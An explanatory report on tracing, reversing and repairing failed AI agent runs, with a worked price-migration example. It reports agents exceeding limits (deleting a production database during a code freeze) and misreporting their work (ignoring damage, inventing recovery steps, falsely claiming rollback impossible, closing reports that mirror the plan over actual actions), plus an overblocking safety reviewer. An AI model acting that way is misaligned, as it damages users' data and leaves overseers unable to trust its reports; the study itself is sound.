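One refuted guess was that the browsing agent had caused the failure by not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file. The edit was an instruction to open it, which the agent did, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to go to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. A test can therefore reveal a missing capability even when it can't show which agent made the mistake.

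The success rates are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the model that wrote the edits had the correct answer to the task, which a company debugging a new failure won't have. DoVer did better than two methods in which the model criticises its own final answer, which repaired none of 26 failures. But those comparisons also don't show how often the same reruns would have succeeded without an edit.

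That matters a great deal with only three reruns. Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of succeeding from some point with no help at all. An edit that does nothing would still produce at least two successes out of three with probability

3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³ ≈ 0.43

so DoVer's rule would support a useless repair 43% of the time. Most of the tasks in the table were harder than this for the agents, which makes lucky repairs rarer, but the table alone can't show how rare.

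### A repair or a lucky second try

*Repair or Resample*, by Luan and colleagues, examines a problem with full restarts. The agent makes every decision again, so a success may mean only that it took another route. In one case, the task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages that the agents retrieved lacked the data. After an unguided restart, the agents still had no data and answered 30%, admitting that they had relied on general weather patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer and counted the run as a repair.

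Luan and colleagues tested how much targeted repair adds by trying six methods on each of the 536 failed runs from their replay tests. Three methods restarted the task up to three times. The other three had one attempt, in which they added an instruction at a chosen step of a replayed run.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after asking the agent to reflect | up to 3 | 4.29% |
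| Restart with a critic's standard advice | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Specific instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Fixed rules flagged a step as suspicious if it showed symptoms such as a repeated action or an ignored error, and a language model confirmed or rejected each flag. The agent then received instructions containing the symptoms and the evidence from the trace. Unlike DoVer's edits, these instructions did not use the correct answer or the benchmark's verdict.

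The 20.15% result is strong evidence that a specific instruction at a well-chosen point helps more than just running the agent again. The results for the two feedback methods are weaker evidence about feedback in general, because the agent saw only its failed final answer and a standard request to reconsider it, not the trace.

Luan and colleagues changed both where the rerun started and the message, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Their table also lacks the most direct comparison, an unedited rerun from the same suspicious step. They did run unedited replays, but scored them only for whether the same failure returned, which it did about 81% of the time. The other 19% includes both successes and different failures. Successes were probably a small part of that, since three full restarts together repaired just 7% of the cases, but without their exact rate, one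 can't subtract it from the 20.15% to isolate the effect of the message.

### Forty reruns of the price migration

The company's engineers can run that comparison on their own failure. They use the same set-up as in the test from step 32, but start just before step 12. They leave 20 reruns unchanged, and in another 20 they add one sentence to the model's request: "The discount field holds a percentage."

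Since the harness can't tell a correct migration from a wrong one, they calculate the 500 correct prices separately and check both the database and the recorded notices against them. The results, again invented, are these:

| Reruns from before step 12 | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9 | 11 |
| Edited | 18 | 2 |

Someone who ran only the edited version would report that the repair works 90% of the time. But 45% of the runs succeed without it, so the estimated effect is

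18/20 − 9/20 = 0.45

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the engineers repeated the whole test, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.13

A rough 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.20 to 0.70. The sentence almost certainly helps, but 20 reruns of each kind are too few to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. Halving the standard error would take 80 reruns of each kind.

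Explaining this 40-step run already takes 1,160 steps, because each of the 40 reruns covers 29 steps. Testing an edit with a weaker effect would take far more. The engineers would need almost 400 reruns of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 55%.

If the agent misreads this field about half the time, as the unedited row suggests, other migrations that used the field may contain the same mistake, including some that nobody has complained about. Someone should check those prices too.

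But a successful edit doesn't prove that step 12 was at fault. The same sentence added at step 5 would still be in the context at step 12 and would probably help just as much. If it were added at step 13, it might prompt the agent to recalculate before the first write. The 40 reruns show that adding the sentence prevents the failure. To explain the failure, the engineers also need the table of starting points, which shows where the agent went wrong.

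### When several steps are jointly to blame

Sometimes more than one step causes a failure. In one Who&When case that Ma and colleagues re-examined, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In a long run, an agent that abandons one plan for another may make a separate mistake in each, and correcting either plan might be enough for the run to succeed.

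Suppose the agent in the price migration was also supposed to check one new price against a worked example in the plan's terms, but skipped the check. The migration now fails only if the agent both misreads the discount and skips the check. Suppose also that whenever the agent redoes either step, it gets that step wrong 30% of the time.

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
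| Only the misreading | 0.3 |
| Only the skipped check | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure by 0.7. Redoing both lowers it by only 0.91, less than the 1.4 you get by adding the two effects.

*Causal Agent Replay* divides the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could enter. If the misreading enters first, it raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3. If it enters second, it raises it from 0.3 to 1. Its share is

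½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455

and so is the share of the skipped check. Together they account for the whole 0.91. In an artificial test with the same total, the software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps, and about 0 for a third that played no part.

A run of forty steps has over a trillion possible combinations, too many to test, so the software samples a limited number of random orders. Some combinations also make little sense. For example, if the agent reads the discount correctly at step 12 but the replay keeps step 13 as recorded, the agent still writes $70. It is more practical to choose two or three suspect steps by reading the trace and divide the blame only among them.

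The company can make repairs without dividing the blame. Clarifying the discount field and enforcing the check would each reduce the failures, so the company should do both if both are easy.

### What the record must hold

These tests can't be run from an ordinary message log. Ma and colleagues couldn't rerun the published Who&When failures because the logs contained the agents' messages but not the state needed to restore the runs, so they had to collect new ones. For one framework, adding the ability to save and restore that state took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

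Even a record that allows a rerun may leave out where the agent's information came from. Shah and Kathrotia propose an entry each time the harness moves information between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the environment. The entry identifies what went in and what came out, with a hash and a source label for each piece, and lists the checks that the harness made. These are some of the transfers they cover:

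| Transfer | What to record | What it could reveal in the price migration |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a tool result | The source of each piece of text | Which call returned the "10" |
| Shortening the context | Which constraints the summary kept or dropped | The summary lost the words "discounts are percentages" |
| Saving or merging memories | The source and authority of each entry, and what it replaced | A note from an old plan with dollar discounts |
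| Taking an action | The inputs behind it, the approval, and how often the agent has used that approval | One approval covered two mailings |
| Rolling back | Matching snapshots of the context, memory, environment and model server | A rerun started with leftovers from the failed run |

The second row could change the diagnosis. Suppose the harness had dropped the unit when it shortened the context at step 10. The agent's first wrong sentence would still be at step 12, but the agent would have had no way to tell what "10" meant. Reruns from just before step 12 would all start with the same defective summary, and the engineers might conclude that the model can't read discounts. This is a realistic risk, since in one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, methods for shortening the context kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints.

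Researchers tested their records on 240 artificial runs, half of them with planted faults. By following the recorded links backwards, software found the exact faulty step in 98.3% of the faulty runs. It found the step in 16.7% of them with only a log of tool calls, and in 10.8% with a standard format for tracing agents. When the links between pieces of information were removed from the full record, the share fell to 48.3%.

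The 98.3% isn't comparable with DeFA's 52.7% because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records are designed to expose, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. In the original price migration, every transfer worked. The "10" reached the model intact, but the model misread it. The records could rule out the harness but couldn't explain the misreading, so the engineers would still need the 40 reruns.

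Those reruns also depend on the last row of the table. A model server may store its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, to avoid repeating them. If an engineer rolls back the agent but continues in the same server session, calculations from the abandoned part may remain. In tests by Zhang and Yang that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored calculations corrected every case. Each of the 40 reruns should therefore start in a fresh session. If the provider doesn't reveal what its server has stored, the harness should resend the whole context and record that it couldn't check.

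## Undoing partial work and resuming the run

After the engineers trace the error to step 12, the billing database still contains 500 wrong prices, and 60 customers still have incorrect notices. Restoring the agent's context to step 12 doesn't correct the database or the notices. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from changes in the outside world, which software can reverse only in some cases.

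The repair goes in this order:

1. Stop new writes, and find out what happened to any call that is still open.
2. Use the trace to list every effect on the outside world.
3. Sort the effects into those the company can restore, those it can only compensate for with a new action, and those it can't repair.
4. Check what customers, colleagues and other programs have changed since.
5. Restore and compensate, and log each repair.
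6. Verify the result in the affected systems.
7. Resume the run from a checkpoint.

The list of effects must include calls that returned an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the connection broke just after the mail service accepted a batch, the trace would show a failed call, but the customers would still get their notices. The engineers should therefore check the mail service's own records too.

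### Sorting the effects

| Effect | Reversible? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 488 prices on accounts that nobody has edited since | Yes, if the company saved the old prices | Write the old price back |
| 12 prices on accounts that customers have edited since | Not automatically | A person works out each price |
| 60 wrong notices | No, but the company can compensate | Send a correction |

*Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much. The migration involved no such action, but only by luck. If a notice had shown one customer another customer's price, no later message could have undone the disclosure.

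A tool's name doesn't show which group its effects belong to. The company can restore what "update_prices" changed only because it kept the old prices. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format in which developers declare in advance how reversible each tool call is. The Model Context Protocol already has hints for tools that only read and tools that may destroy data, but its specification warns against trusting hints from an untrusted source. *POLAR* (2026) instead uses software to search for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed call, and rejects the proposed call if it seems too hard to reverse. The software doesn't simulate the full state after the action, so the sequence it finds may not work.

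*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require every rule that allows an action with side effects to also specify a compensating action. The company would then have had to decide how to handle wrong notices before the agent could send any notices. According to the paper, today's production software falls furthest short of this design on rollback. Rollback is also rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

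### Compensation in reverse order

Databases normally group related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction holds on to the data it uses and keeps shorter ones waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, with other work allowed in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran. If *T*ⱼ is the last transaction that finished before the job failed, and *C*ⱼ is its compensation, the full sequence is

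*T*₁, *T*₂, ..., *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, ..., *C*₂, *C*₁

When two steps change the same thing, the software should undo the later one first. Suppose the agent had changed the price of account 1 twice, from $80 to $70 and then from $70 to $63. The log holds the price that each write replaced. If the software undoes the later write first, the price goes back to $70 and then to $80. If it undoes the earlier write first, the price goes to $80 and then to $70, so the account ends up at $70 instead of its original $80.

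The software can undo calls in reverse order only if it knows the order in which they ran, which may be unclear when calls run in parallel. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by waiting for each external call to finish before starting the next.

In the price migration, the agent wrote to each account only once, so the engineers can restore the 18 batches in any order. But if they undid the whole run in strict reverse order, the corrections to the notices would go out first, because the agent sent the notices last. The database would still hold the wrong prices, and a customer who read the correction and then checked the account would still find $70. A correction is a new message that has to quote the right price, not a true inverse of the notice, so the engineers should send it only after that price is in the database.

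Someone also has to define each compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the compensating tool and its inputs. The objection is strong here, because a model that misread "10" as dollars could make the same mistake when it calculates a refund. It is safer for developers to write the compensations in advance and for ordinary code to keep them in a stack and run the most recently added first.

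A compensation can fail like any other action. If the server crashes after restoring 300 of the 488 prices, the software still has to restore the other 188. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) require that a compensation complete once it has started.

### The 12 accounts that customers have edited

Suppose a customer moved from the $80 plan to the $240 plan an hour after the agent's write. If the engineers restored the saved row, they would cancel the upgrade. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* warns that simply restoring the original state can overwrite changes that others have made in the meantime. The engineers can avoid this with a conditional command:

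```
UPDATE accounts
SET price = 80
WHERE id = 'account_1'
  AND row_version = 5103;
```

The database raises the version number whenever anyone changes the row, and the agent's write set it to 5103. If a customer has edited the account since, the number is higher and the command changes nothing. In the migration, 488 commands succeed and 12 accounts go to a person. A successful restoration also raises the number, so software that repeats the command after a crash must first check its log, or it will treat its own repair as a customer's edit.

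For those 12 accounts, it helps to ask, as Korth and colleagues do, what the database would contain if the faulty transaction had never run but all the others had. The upgraded customer would be on the $240 plan with a 10% discount, so the price should be $216.

That assumes the customer would have upgraded anyway. If the customer was among the 60 who got a notice, the wrong price in it may have prompted the upgrade. The company could undo everything that depended on the wrong prices, including the customers' own choices, but database designers try to avoid such chains of cancellations, and customers would probably dislike them even more. Korth and colleagues give the example of a shop that takes back a purchase and must still decide whether to cancel the order it placed to restock the item, and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. The billing lead faces a similar policy question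 about whether to honour a price the company quoted by mistake.

### Testing a past decision against the live state

The open-source library auditable automates part of this check. For each consequential decision, it saves a snapshot of the data the decision relied on, such as the remaining budget for a payment. Developers write a policy, a function that takes data and an action and returns whether the data justifies the action. According to auditable's *LIVE* documentation, the software first applies the policy to the live data and, if the action fails that test, then applies it to the snapshot.

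| Justified by the live data? | Justified by the snapshot? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Allow |
| No | Yes | Rollback |
| No | No | Block |
| The policy can't decide | – | Human review |

In this library, "replay" means only evaluating the policy again, not playback or a rerun of the agent. The name "block" can also mislead, because a "block" verdict after an action reverses it, just as "rollback" does. The log records which verdict caused the reversal. Either verdict prevents the action if it comes beforehand.

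In the price migration, the policy could recompute each price from the plan and the discount percentage. An $80 account with a price of $70 fails both tests, so the verdict is "block" and the software reverses the write. If the agent had correctly written $72 and the customer had then moved to the $240 plan, the snapshot would justify $72 but the live data wouldn't, so the verdict would be "rollback". Restoring the old $80 would still be wrong, because the new plan costs $216 after the discount. The verdict only shows that a decision no longer holds, so someone still has to work out what should replace it.

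In the project's main example, an agent approves a payment of $2,083.20 that the budget covers at the time. Six days later the budget has dropped below that amount, and the software reverses the payment. It is doubtful whether a company should do this to a supplier that has already delivered.

A payment can trigger its own reversal by reducing the budget it is checked against. If an agent pays $6,000 from a budget of $10,000, the live budget falls to $4,000. The documentation's sample policy would then return "rollback" because the payment exceeds the live budget, unless the developers add the payment back first. The reversal also needs a payment system that supports it. The library's bundled ledger is a demonstration that moves no real money. If the software has no receipt for the original action, it reports that it can't compensate.

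### Why a restored agent may act twice

If the harness restores the agent to just before step 31, the agent will send the first 60 notices again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving system stores the key with its reply. When a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored reply without acting again.

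Checking for duplicates by key works for ordinary programs because they send the same key on a retry, but a restored agent may generate a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that checked payments for duplicates. After the harness restored the agent to a point before a payment, the bank executed the payment twice in all 10 trials. Without a restore, there were no duplicates in 10 trials. The test used one model and one coding harness, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar side effects for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

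The harness should therefore create the key itself, from facts that stay the same after a restore. For a notice, these could be the name of the migration, the account and the version of the notice. The agent's second attempt then gets the same key as the first, and the mail service ignores the duplicate. A correction needs a different key, or the mail service will ignore that too. If the receiving system doesn't check keys, the harness can't make up for it by keeping better records.

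Zheng and colleagues propose a further check for restored agents. A language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and focusing on those that show the intention, such as the recipient and the amount. If the intention is the same, the software would return the recorded reply. Otherwise, it would block the call until the caller explicitly opens a new branch of the run. They haven't built this check yet, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call.

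Single-use permissions have the same problem, because a restored context may contain an approval that the agent has already used. The record of used approvals must be stored where the rollback doesn't change it.

Agent frameworks also differ in what they repeat when a run resumes. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them without a live model and found that they gave incompatible guarantees:

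| Framework | Completed work after a restart |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not repeated after a pause, but repeated after a crash |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated, although the documentation promises otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Work before a wait within a step repeated, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

A framework that handles one approval correctly may still fail when two arrive together. In Khan's tests, when several processes resumed the same paused run at once, each usually carried out the approved action. If two colleagues approved a batch of notices at nearly the same moment, customers could get the notices twice. Khan proposes recording in a shared database that someone has claimed the approval before any work starts, and refusing everyone else. Khan is an independent researcher who has not yet published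 the test code, so others can't easily check these results.

### Damaged files and a filesystem that can undo

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused files. They consist of 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Of the reports in the first two groups, 44% involved unwanted writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets, and in 42% the harm extended beyond the project folder.

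Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. People rarely post about a file they restored in a minute, so these figures probably overstate how often damage is permanent. The agents' own accounts were unreliable. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it made false claims, including invented recovery steps.

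An agent can also wrongly claim that its actions can't be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he later reported that it had worked. Recovery depends on the backups, which a person can check without asking the agent.

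Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that makes an agent's file changes reversible by default. The agent sees its own changes as usual, but the filesystem stores them separately and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts them. After each command, the filesystem takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, and the abandoned changes stay in the log. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the filesystem can also ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

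In 11 test tasks, a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter also deleted documentation. With the filesystem, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including when a deployment script deleted the source folder. The original files were still safe, but only a user who read the list of changes would have caught the problem. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than in a large project. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with the filesystem as without it (99% and 98%) and needed fewer responses from the user (0.4 per task instead of 0.9).

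Unlike YoloFS, an outbox can hold back an email. *Janus* (2026) describes Cordon, a system that keeps external actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole task. If the price migration had used one, the 60 notices would still have been waiting at step 32 and the company could have deleted them. The drawback is that an outbox delays external actions, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs a reply before it can continue.

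### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, give the agent a way to go back when it gets stuck:

1. At each model call, the software saves a checkpoint *d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is the agent's context and *s*ₜ is the state of the files in its workspace.
2. When the agent thinks its current approach won't work, it calls a tool that lists earlier checkpoints and what happened after each.
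3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note to itself about what failed and what to try instead. Zhuang and colleagues call this rewind memory.
4. The software ends the current process, restores the files, and rebuilds the context from the log without repeating any model or tool calls.
5. It adds the new note and all earlier ones to the restored context, and the agent continues live.

The software plays back the recorded steps up to the checkpoint, then reruns the agent from there with extra information. To restore the files, it keeps its own version history outside the workspace. It removes files the agent created, brings back those the agent deleted and reverses the agent's edits.

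AgentRewind doesn't undo changes outside the workspace. It could repair the price migration if the prices were in a spreadsheet in the agent's folder, but it couldn't restore a billing database or recall a notice. Even inside the workspace, it doesn't restore files that it excludes from its snapshots, such as those with passwords. If the workspace is itself a Git repository, the agent's commits also remain.

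### How much rewinding helped

To test the method, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 software engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it gets a description of the first requirement it failed. The run ends when all requirements pass or when the same one fails five times in a row.

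The evaluation compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. "Continue" has the agent keep working from the current state. "Restart" resets everything and gives the agent a record of its earlier failures. "Safety Review" works like "Continue", but a small language model checks every action first and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

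| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety Review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The gain over continuing is 25.6 percentage points with GPT-5.4, but much of that comes from restarting. The option to go back only part of the way adds 9.8 points. With the smaller model it adds 8.1 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens, so the success rates don't account for how many each strategy used. The advantage over the best alternative was modest on short tasks and larger on long ones.

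With Safety Review, the GPT-5.4 agent completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without a reviewer. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked actions were harmless. The reviewer had only about 4 billion parameters, and the software blocked an action whenever the reviewer failed to give a readable answer. The result is more a warning about this kind of reviewer than about checking actions in general, though it fits the earlier evidence that interruptions can ruin runs that would have succeeded.

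Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding and continuing on the same failures. They took 50 runs in which the agent had got stuck while continuing and made two identical copies of each. Both copies got a message about the repeated failure and a request to try something different, but only one could rewind. The agent recovered in 30% of the runs with rewinding and 8% without it.

They also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time, using GPT-5.4:

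| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewind memory | 51.2% |

Rewinding without restoring the files, or without the note, was worse than never going back, which completed 62.2%. If the software restores only the context, the agent's changes remain in the files, but the context no longer includes any record of them. In the price migration, an agent that calculated new prices from those in the database could then take 10% off the incorrect $70 price already there and write $63. Without the note, the agent may repeat its mistake.

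A task with Astropy, a software library for astronomy, shows why going back part of the way can help. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the library's handling of an image format and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the images were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. With every strategy that Zhuang and colleagues describe for this task, the agent had trouble:

- When it continued, it repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
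- When it restarted, it got the original files back each time but lost its repairs. After 26 restarts it met 8 requirements.
- With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake with the setting and then went back to just before the catalogue program. This kept the repairs and restored the six files. The note warned about the setting, and the agent met all 10 requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues designed MettleBench, and many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse, so the benchmark suits a method for reversing them. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks. The agent completed 83.1% of them with AgentRewind, 78.7% by continuing and 70.8% by restarting. The difference between the first two is about four tasks, which could be due to chance.

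In all these tests, the agent chose the checkpoint without a human reviewer, and it received feedback from the benchmark on which requirement had failed. That feedback makes the choice much easier. In the price migration, every write returned success, so the agent would have had no reason to go back until someone told it the prices were wrong. Even then, it might choose step 13, where the writes began, and keep the misreading in its context.

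### Resuming the price migration

The engineers restore the 488 old prices and return the agent's context to just before step 12. The restored agent also needs a note, which the harness should build from the trace and the company's systems. It could look like this:

```
Restored to: before step 12
Discount field: percentage
Still in effect: 60 wrong notices (list A)
Do not change: 12 accounts assigned to the billing lead (list B)
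Do not send: any notice or correction before the price check passes
```

The agent could ignore the last two lines, so the harness should also refuse writes to the accounts on list B and keep all mail in an outbox. The agent then writes the 488 new prices, and the billing lead settles the other 12. Before any mail goes out, someone compares the database with a separate calculation of all 500 prices, using the billing lead's decisions for those 12.

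The harness releases the 440 remaining notices and the 60 corrections only after that, and each text needs a new permission. Customers on both lists need a correction that quotes the price for their current plan. The job is finished when the database holds 500 correct prices and the mail service's records show that each customer got either one correct notice or one correction.

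## What reviewers find and miss when they read a trace

To repair the price migration, people have to recognise at step 32 that the prices are wrong, approve the new notices and settle the 12 accounts that customers have edited. Even if the trace contains everything they need, they can read it and miss the error. The experiments on this are small. In the most relevant ones, reviewers missed about half the errors and were often confident that nothing was wrong.

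### Three studies at Microsoft Research

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

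In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results measure the person and the agent together.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 attempts | The log listed three added items, but the basket held two |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
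| Compare annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent often estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

In the second study, participants returned to finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They had the full trace and one of three summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

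| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find.

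For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching places in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Original | New | Hedges' g |
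|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. They rejected two right answers with the original interface and none with the new one.

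### What 12 participants can show

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For two separate groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ measurements,

*g* = (1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9)) × (*mean*₁ − *mean*₂) / *s*

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation. Participants caught 13 wrong answers with each interface, and *s* was about 61.7 seconds, so

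*g* = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen time with the new interface would be shorter than one with the original in about 68% of cases.

All three effect estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the time effect (−0.65) extends up to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with a moderate loss or a large gain. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. The comparisons of time and confidence also include only selected judgments, so the people and tasks may differ between the two sides.

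If a better interface raised the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch from 54% to 75%, a study would need about 78 judgments of wrong answers with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This one had 24. Reviewers accepted 11 of those 24 wrong answers, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from 28% to 65%. A study this small can show that competent people make a particular mistake and, if they explain their decisions, why they make it. Those explanations are the most useful part of the three studies.

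### Why a wrong answer looks right

In the second study, participants most often accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The price migration would easily pass that test, because a careful employee would have taken the same steps, and a flowchart of them would look the same whether the prices were right or wrong.

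Leaving out the process also causes problems. Participants who had the specification found it hard to follow without that context, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and two with the citation summary.

Developers rely on similar shortcuts at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof, skimmed the output, or trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about.

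An agent's closing report is a poor way to check whether the agent followed its plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found that these reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That alone is not a fault, since a short report has to leave out most actions. But the further a run departed from its plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree just when the agent did something else. The study can't show how often reports contain false claims, because the model that judged the claims agreed with a human on only 55 of 99.

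**Hidden assumptions.** Agents fill gaps in their instructions, often without asking. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because of a question in the interface and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, warns that default settings and hidden terms are easier to miss when the agent chooses for the user. Watching live didn't reliably help, since eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and the browser, and they often missed actions. In the price migration, the trace presents "Discount is in dollars" as a fact, without showing that the agent chose between two readings.

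**What the agent never looked for.** A trace has no entry for a search the agent never ran. One participant in the third study could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the agent's search was complete. In the price migration, the trace likewise has no entry for the definition of the discount field, because the agent never looked it up.

Sometimes the trace contains the evidence, but nobody uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of the failed runs examined contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The plan's terms, which the pricing agent read before step 12, are an example. A reviewer with the whole trace also has these terms, but they are mixed in with everything else the agent read.

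Reviewers sometimes change their criteria during a review. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Others changed the task after they saw a partial result. Such changes are harmless with recipes, but someone who has found 20 prices plausible may start to accept any plausible price among the other 480. The company should write down the requirement before the review starts and log any later change and who made it.

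### What the job demands of the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that we should expect such lapses, given how companies set up the job. The same person wants the agent to finish the work, approves its actions, checks their accuracy and has to foresee their consequences. To do this well, the reviewer must keep the plan, the current state and the earlier actions in mind, while the information is spread over long texts and several screens. Repeated approval requests add fatigue.

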